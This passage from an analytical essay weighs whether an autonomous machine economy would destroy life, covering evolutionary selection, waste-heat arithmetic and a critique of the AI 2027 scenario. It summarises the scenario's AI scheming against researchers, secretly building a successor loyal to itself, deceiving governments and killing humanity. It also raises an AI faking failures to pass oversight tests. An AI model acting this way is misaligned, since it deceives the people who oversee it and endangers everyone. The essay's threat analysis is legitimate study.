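Yen also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can always decide correctly whether another program will behave safely. But a controller could refuse to install any program it couldn't check. Yen excludes this by defining the AI as a machine with no limits on its decisions, which Linda called an odd definition. Part of the impossibility therefore comes from the definition.

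Accurate copying is another way to resist selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), long before Ellen's post. Yudkowsky was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation". Yudkowsky used Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄.

Here *z* is a trait, such as how much copper a pump sheds, and *w* is the number of successors a machine leaves. The bars mark averages, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. If every machine is an exact copy, *z* doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and the trait stays the same. A large change also requires the link between the trait and the number of successors to persist over many generations.

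Computers can copy software almost perfectly. A 256-bit checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and a randomly damaged copy has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching it. If machines made a billion copies a second for a billion years and damaged every one, the chance that any would pass the check would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

Ellen accepts that error correction works for individual bits, but says that variation also enters when machines learn new programs, when repairs alter hardware, and when old parts are connected differently and do new things. At these levels it is harder to say what counts as an error. Ellen cites research on how an attacker could hide a flaw in a neural network so that no inspector could feasibly find it. A check that removes every dangerous variant it can detect still leaves the undetectable ones to spread.

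This is a good reply to the checksum argument, but it doesn't establish that the remaining errors must accumulate. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a reader argued that engineers can spend extra resources on backups so that small errors cancel out. A defender of the theory gave the example of Boeing, which had improved its controls after two crashes and still let an airliner fly with a door that came off. But nobody died, and airlines then inspected the same part on other aircraft, which stopped the error from spreading.

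A controller can also go wrong. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* describes this as an infinite regress, because whatever corrects the controller would need a corrector too, but suggests that redundancy might solve it. Suppose nine copies of a controller vote on every decision, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year, and the others repair it at the end of the year. The chance that at least five go wrong in the same year is about 1 in 8 trillion. This works only if the copies fail independently, and machines with the same software can easily make the same mistake, as Waymo's cars have shown.

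Supporters of the theory have said they can prove it. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, one supporter replied that people would first have to spend a lot of time understanding the premises. Until someone publishes a proof that others can check, the claim of impossibility is a conjecture.

### Competition, restraint and leaving the Earth

Natural selection needs competitors, so a single AI that controlled all the machines might escape it. A commenter on *The Control Problem* argued that such an AI, if it cared about people, would notice the danger and leave nothing important to selection. Ellen replied that this assumes the AI could have that control, which is the point in dispute. Supporters of the theory add that parts of a single system can still compete, as cancer cells do in a body.

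Bodies can suppress cancer very well, though. A whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get a thousand times as much cancer. Ellen replies that cancer harms its host, so evolution favors bodies that fight it, whereas a machine part that poisons people doesn't harm other machines. Safeguards for people would only slow the machines down, like "a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria", and selection would remove them.

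That seems right if many groups of machines compete, because those that dropped the safeguards would grow faster. It is much less convincing for a single system with no rivals, which could keep the safeguards without being outgrown. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* nevertheless presents the argument as independent of how many AIs there are.

Machines might also leave some of the Earth alone because the last forests and farms would be worth little to them. This idea is supported by Greenblatt's estimate that sparing people would delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* calls the idea "grasping at straws" and asks sceptics to explain why any place would stay off limits forever. But anyone who claims that restraint is impossible has to show why it must fail. Governments have banned mining in Antarctica since 1998, which shows that a large group can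 leave resources alone for decades. However, mining there would be so expensive that the ban has faced little pressure.

One reader suggested that an AI that cared about people would shut itself down once it realized it would become dangerous, like a villager bitten by a werewolf. A defender of the theory replied that by then the AI might have other goals it wanted to survive for.

Moving industry off the planet would remove much of the conflict between machines and life. Space has constant sunlight and no oxygen to corrode metal. But factories that stayed on Earth would have mines, roads and power lines close by, and could probably grow faster than those that left. If most machines left, life would be protected only if something kept the remaining ones from multiplying to replace them.

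Parts of the debate could become more measurable. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators for assessing the risks of AI. Assessing those risks is a much more modest aim than proving that machines must destroy life.

### Waste heat

Waste heat is the easiest by-product of a machine economy to calculate, because nearly all the energy machines use eventually becomes heat, whatever they do with it. People now use about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this is 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), so waste heat has hardly any effect on the global climate today.

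Growth could change that. One degree of lasting warming takes roughly 1.2 watts per square metre, so ten degrees takes 12, which is 300 times today's waste heat. That is about eight doublings. If energy use grows by 3% a year, the time needed is

ln 300 / ln 1.03 ≈ 190 years.

If a robot economy doubled its energy use every year, it would take about eight years to produce enough heat to make Earth uninhabitable. The oceans would delay the warming slightly, since the economy would need roughly eleven years to release enough heat to warm their top 100 metres by ten degrees.

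Balbi and Lingam use a simpler model of the climate. If *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre, the warming in degrees is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^¼ − 1],

where 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs per square metre. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so Balbi and Lingam treat its results as underestimates. By this formula, ten degrees of warming takes 35 watts per square metre instead of 12. At 3% growth, though, that only moves the date from about 190 years away to 230.

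Balbi and Lingam consider several thresholds for life. The table applies their formula to three of them, starting from today's energy use:

| Warming | Possible effect | Multiple of today's waste heat | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is fast | 510 | 630 | 210 | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 1,100 | 700 | 240 | 10 |
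| 42 °C | A "moist greenhouse", in which the planet gradually loses its water to space | 4,300 | 840 | 280 | 12 |

The dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the threshold. Even if better efficiency cut the machines' waste heat to a tenth, it would delay the dates by only 78 years at 3% annual growth, or by a little over three years if energy use doubled every year.

Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes for a growing civilisation: it overheats its planet and dies out, it stops growing, or it moves some of its industry into space. No physical law makes the first outcome inevitable for a machine economy, but selection might lead to it if machines that kept growing displaced those that stopped.

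### Why solar power is different

A nuclear or gas plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel. A solar panel mostly diverts sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and the electricity turns into heat somewhere else. The panel adds heat to the planet only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels could reduce the heating to about 30% of what fuel would cause for the same energy use.

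How much heat real solar panels add to the planet depends on the surface they cover. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the sunlight and turns 20% into electricity. On grass that reflects 25%, the panel absorbs an extra 15% of the sunlight, which adds 0.75 units of heat for each unit of electricity. On pale sand that reflects 40%, it adds 1.5 units. On the sea, which reflects about 6%, it cools the planet slightly. A nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

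A solar economy would run out of land before it warmed the planet by ten degrees. Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's lunar factory, gives the necessary figures in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). Machines that covered all the land and captured sunlight with 30% efficiency could collect about 6,000 terawatts. That is 300 times today's energy use, or about eight doublings. The same growth with nuclear power or fossil fuels would warm the planet by ten degrees. With solar power, the warming would be only about five degrees if the panels reflected 10% of the sunlight and the land they covered had reflected 25%. But the panels would block nearly all the light from plants on land, so people would starve.

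The machines could float more panels on the oceans or put them in orbit. Beaming power down from orbit would heat the Earth much as a reactor does, because it would add energy from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

### Freitas's speed limit

Freitas was mainly concerned with microscopic machines that copy themselves out of living matter, a danger often called "gray goo". Nobody has built such a machine. In theory, one that copied itself in 100 seconds could multiply and use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours, if it could spread fast enough. Freitas found that heat would greatly slow the process.

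Building a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 megajoules, and the Earth's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Converting all of that matter into machines would therefore release around 5 × 10²³ joules, which the planet would have to radiate into space. The faster the machines worked, the hotter the surface would become. Freitas calculated that the conversion would take about 20 months if warming were limited to about 4 °C. The last doubling would take four months at an average surface temperature of 27 °C and 12 days at 100 °C. Freitas thought this would help defenders, because the heat from fast machines would make them easier to detect.

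The 20-month case releases heat at about 10,000 terawatts, or 20 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives nearly six degrees of warming for this much heat, more than Freitas estimated, partly because he left out the greenhouse effect. Freitas limits how fast the machines can convert material, since the heat would stop once they had converted everything, but an economy that runs indefinitely would keep giving off heat, so its size would have to be limited.

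As temperatures rose, Freitas's machines would lose their food before they broke down. Living cells boil at 100 °C, sugar caramelises at 160 °C and wood can catch fire at about 230 °C, while the diamond in the machines would burn in air only above roughly 600 °C. But heat would also make the machines less accurate. Freitas cites a tiny force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 27 °C and 3% at 227 °C. Hotter machines would therefore make more copying errors, which would increase the variation available for selection.

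### When the heat would trouble the machines

Waste heat would affect machines locally long before it changed the global climate. A one-gigawatt data centre on a square kilometre gives off 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as full sunshine at noon. Its operators have to remove this heat from the start, and crowding many such sites together makes that harder. Machines would therefore have some reason to limit heat, but mainly around their own equipment.

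Global warming would become expensive for the machines at around 20 °C of warming, mainly because it would strain transformers and tropical data centres. That much warming would take 24 watts per square metre, only one doubling of energy use beyond the level that warms the planet by 10 °C. The machines would get from 10 °C to 20 °C in 23 years if their energy use grew 3% a year, or in one year if it doubled annually.

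About one more doubling could end the stable climate. According to climate models, a hot, humid atmosphere can radiate at most about 280 to 300 watts per square metre into space. The Earth already absorbs about 240 from the Sun, so another 40 to 60 of waste heat, or 1,000 to 1,500 times today's, would bring it to the limit. Beyond that, the oceans would eventually evaporate completely. At ten watts per square metre above the limit, this would take about 20,000 years, so the machines would have time to reduce their waste heat, but few people would still be alive.

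Machines could also offset the heat by blocking sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and sunshades in space. Blocking about 5% of the sunlight would cancel the 12 watts per square metre that cause ten degrees of warming. If the machines did this early to avoid having to cool their factories, they would keep the planet cool enough for people too.

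## AI 2027: a robot economy first, human extinction after

Ellen's theory and the waste-heat figures both start from a machine economy that already runs itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario, with dates, of how one might arise. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and has two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In the race ending, the AIs kill everyone, but only after people have spent two years helping them build factories and robots. The dependence objection is much weaker against this scenario than against one in which everyone dies tomorrow.

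### The race ending

By September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but a committee of company managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human and advises most of the American government. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing.

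Both countries then open special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and governments waive the usual permits. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

| Date in the scenario | The robot economy | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | The zones open and make mostly equipment for more factories | Build the factories under AI direction |
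| End of 2028 | Output reaches a million new robots a month | Still supply materials and labour |
| Late 2029 | The zones are full, and new ones open around the world | Mostly live on a generous basic income |
| Early 2030 | Machines fill the zones and large parts of the ocean | Let the AI expand onto their land |
| Mid-2030 | Factories and solar panels have been spreading over prairies and icecaps for three months | Die in an attack by the AI |
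| 2035 | Machines work throughout the solar system | Survive only as stored genomes and brain scans |

In *AI 2027*, the machines' growth is "too fast to avoid pollution", but the pollution doesn't kill people. The AI attacks the remaining humans because they are in its way. Afterwards, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth, and little remains of its animals and plants except their stored genomes. A footnote adds that the AI could have preserved the Earth and mined Mercury and the asteroids instead. It destroys the biosphere because it doesn't value it.

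Agent-5 is far more capable than the human-level machines Karnofsky had in mind. But Kokotajlo and colleagues think the political part of the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The industrial part may not need superintelligence either, though growth would probably be slower without it.

### Converting car factories

Kokotajlo expects a company with superintelligent AI to buy up car factories and convert them to make robots, because cars and robots use similar parts. American car factories made a similar switch during the Second World War, to tanks and aircraft. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that learning to control the robots would be fast but making enough of them would be harder. At first, the AI would coach unskilled workers through every step by phone.

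According to the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. This assumes one robot per car, which is a reasonable guess. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American humanoid factory that now makes 150–500 robots a year could eventually make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot of floor, compared with 0.1 vehicles for a car plant.

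The assumed speed is harder to defend. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, factories are converted about five times as fast as in the past. Denain and Rivière report that refitting an American car plant takes 6–10 months, so the same work would have to take five to nine weeks. Much of the time is spent installing and testing precision equipment, which has to be manufactured first.

Wartime growth rates also fall short of what the scenario requires. American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during World War II, and synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, grew about 4.7-fold. Makers shipped about 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026. If half of the scenario's million robots a month are humanoids, production would have to grow nearly sevenfold every year from that quarter to reach that rate by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière leave out superintelligent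 managers and robots that build robots, both of which might make growth that fast possible.

Kokotajlo and colleagues use "robots" to mean general-purpose humanoids, driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment. If vacuum cleaners and drones also counted, factories would already be making about four million robots a month.

### Estimates of how fast it could grow

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous, and faster while it could trade with people and salvage materials from their old equipment. They point out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about 1.5 million tons. They infer from the weight of the Empire State Building that the plant weighs well under a million tons.

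This comparison leaves out most of the supply chain. The plant receives its steel, glass and chips from other factories, so an economy that copied itself would also have to copy the steelworks, the mines and the power stations. The result also depends on the product. If UBTech's plant in Liuzhou weighed as much per unit of floor area as the Empire State Building, it would weigh about 20,000 tonnes and need 28 years at its planned output to make its own weight in humanoid robots.

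A better method is to count what every industry needs from every other. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses American government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and the buildings and machines each one owned. He assumes that AI can do all human work but that technology doesn't otherwise improve, then calculates how fast such an economy could grow if it used its output to build more of itself. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

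Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building extra factories makes little sense when there is nobody to work in them. If factories could make their own workers, this limit would disappear. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

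*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, divides the growth into three stages:

- AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers, and the factories copy themselves about once a year.
- Tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

The last estimate relies partly on living things. Kokotajlo similarly argues that physics allows such rapid growth, since grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in hours. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's essay objected to treating biology as the speed limit, since evolution need not have found the fastest design. But robots are still far from growing as algae do. Algae build themselves from water, air and a few dissolved minerals, while a robot needs chips, magnets and gearboxes. Waste heat would also eventually slow such rapid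 growth.

### Payback, lifetime and the slowest supplier

Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of a person who earns $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. UBTech's humanoids are about 40% as productive as a person, and at that rate the robot would need 2,500 hours. If it wore out after 1,250 hours, it would earn back only half its price.

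Robots that pay for themselves in six weeks don't make an economy that doubles in six weeks, because they need factories to work in and materials to work with. Let *T* be the time in years that the whole system, from mines to robots, takes to produce its own equivalent, and let *L* be the average life of its equipment. If all the output goes into new equipment, the doubling time in years is

ln 2 / (1/*T* − 1/*L*).

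| Time to produce its own equivalent | Average life of equipment | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 9 months |
| 1 year | 2 years | 17 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | Never doubles |
| 2 years | 20 years | 18 months |
| 5 years | 20 years | 4.6 years |

The average covers buildings and power stations as well as robots, so it matters less if the robots are fragile. Binder finds that growth would hardly change if the robots and their chips cost ten times as much. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs ten times as much per year of work, so this finding partly answers Lee's objection that robots break down too often. The machines could keep replacing broken robots, provided that other robots could do the work.

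The speed of growth may depend more on the slowest supplier. Binder also modelled the years just after human-level AI arrives, when there are few robots and not enough machine tools to build more. In that model, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, but electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. In AI 2027's race ending, large parts of the ocean are filled less than two years after the zones open.

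The scenario's geography doesn't fit its growth rate either. A tenth of the ocean is about 36 million square kilometres. Solar panels over that area, averaging 40 watts per square metre, would supply some 1,400 terawatts, or 70 times what humanity uses now. Even if the robot economy used as much energy as all of humanity by the end of 2028, it would have to double about every ten weeks to need that much by early 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues say growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would shorten a doubling time of 20 years to about eight months. At that rate, the economy would grow less than fourfold over the same period.

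The machines would probably cover much less of the planet by 2030 than AI 2027 describes, unless they were spread thinly. Covering less wouldn't save the people in the story, since the AI needs only enough industry to maintain itself. Even limited building on the icecaps would affect the climate disproportionately. On snow that reflects 80% of sunlight, a solar panel adds about 3.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, more than a nuclear plant does.

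### Construction, permits and raw materials

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says sceptics expect shortages of computing power to slow AI research, and construction times and regulations to slow automation. If both happen, AIs spend decades becoming a little smarter, automating a little more of the economy and using that to become smarter again. In *AI 2027*, the AIs instead become superintelligent on existing computers, before the robot economy starts.

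Machines would still have to wait for factories to be built. Denain and Rivière report that building one takes at least six to nine months in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Binder's estimate of a doubling in under two years already allows for such delays, but it applies to an economy that has overcome its initial shortage of robots.

Permits cause some of the Western delay, and the zones remove them. Binder expects governments to agree to this because any state that banned the robots would fall behind as its neighbours grew rich. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a summary of a later interview with him, reports that he expects roughly annual doubling even with heavy regulation. Countries sometimes give up profitable technology for decades, as several have done with nuclear power, but they seldom face a rival whose industry doubles every year. At that rate,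 a two-year lead would mean four times the production.

A shortage of raw materials might delay the growth but seems unlikely to stop it. Mining accounts for only about 1% of the output in Binder's automated economy, so even much higher mining costs would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the machines to use human mines first and then open their own, including on the seabed.

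But an input that makes up a small share of total cost can still be slow to expand. A new mine commonly takes more than ten years from discovery to first production. Permits and fundraising take up much of that time, and the zones would shorten both, but crews would still have to drill, dig and build roads. The gearboxes in a humanoid's joints pose a similar problem, since making six million humanoids a year would require twelve times today's gearbox output.

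Binder also argues that if machines couldn't do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could help with the remaining tasks. This is a good argument about growth, but the economy would still stop if everyone died while any essential task needed people. In the race ending, the AI avoids this problem by waiting to kill people until they do almost nothing it needs. By late 2029, only a few niche human industries still trade with the robots, for instance by collecting old equipment for scrap.

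### Buterin's reply

Most critics of *AI 2027* argued that AI would advance more slowly. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while hardly improving everyone else's ability to defend themselves. Medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people are helpless against a biological attack in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by then, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect new diseases.

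Buterin doesn't think these defences would make people safe, but an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail, even partly. He names three conditions for this to work. Local authorities, not the dominant AI's agents, must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack all the defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to build them.

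In AI 2027's race ending, the first condition fails long before the attack. Agent-5 is already in the American military, and the second-strongest AI, which is Chinese, makes a deal with it at humanity's expense. A second AI protects people only if it is on their side. Buterin is aware of this and wants governments to spread AI and defensive technology widely. He thinks that racing to build one dominant AI removes the protection people would need if that AI turned against them.

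The risk that an attack would only partly succeed would also deter an AI more while it still needed people. If an attack failed in 2028, the survivors could refuse to repair its power lines. By 2030, in the story, robots do the repairs, so the AI could survive a failed attack and try again. Buterin's defences against disease would not stop factories from taking over farmland or polluting the air. If the AI kept expanding without attacking, people would have to defend their land as well as their health.

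### The scenario compared with events

Events up to December 2026 can test the scenario's claims about the software progress it expects first, but not its main physical claims, because the zones and mass-produced robots don't appear until 2028.

That progress has been somewhat slower than in the story. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put it at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, the group raised this to roughly 70–90%. It judged the chapter on automated coding in early 2026 very accurate. In the next chapter, China merges its best AI researchers into a single national effort in mid-2026, which the group counts as a miss.

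The forecasts have moved in both directions. According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year when the scenario came out, and their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence, with no date for human extinction. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update shortened the forecasts slightly again, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

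If the whole AI 2027 scenario ran at 75% of its original speed, robot production would reach a million a month in about April 2030, and human extinction would follow in about April 2032. At 70–90% speed, extinction would fall between early 2031 and late 2032. The April 2030 date is much easier to reconcile with what factories could build than the original one. A million robots of all kinds a month is 12 million a year, not far above the 5–10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière think plausible by the end of 2030. Extinction in April 2032 would also be close to Cotra's median date for parity in AI production, mid-2032. But robots needn't fall behind schedule by the same proportion as software.

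In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

### Building the robots in the open

Because people want the factories, the AI in *AI 2027* doesn't have to hide them. Lee argued that officials and workers would notice an AI assembling an army and stop it, but in this scenario officials ordered the army and workers took the jobs for the wages. The AI can also learn each trade while the people who know it are still working, and Cotra's best answer to Lee depends on this. If a robot can't fix a pump in 2028, the AI can hire someone to fix it and record how they do it.

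However, the AI has to build in public for about two years. People would see governments suspend permits, power plants go up beside the zones, and factories put most of their output into building more factories. That last sign would be easy to measure, but people might take it for good news. Binder expects that a robot boom would at first raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factory work.

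Kokotajlo and colleagues think the warning would come too late, because the zones open after December 2027, which in their story is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of keeping control. That deadline is a judgement about politics, since in mid-2028 people still run the grid, the mines and the chip factories, and could in principle shut the AI down by stopping work. They don't, because they trust it and it is making them rich. They lose the physical ability to stop it only when robots can take over the repairs, perhaps a year or more later.

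Counting robots wouldn't show when the robot economy could run without people. A better test would be to close a zone to people for a month, with no deliveries and no technicians on call, and see what stopped working. A government could make such tests a condition of waiving permits, but it would have to run them itself, since an AI planning to betray it would have good reason to let a few machines fail so that it still seemed to need people.
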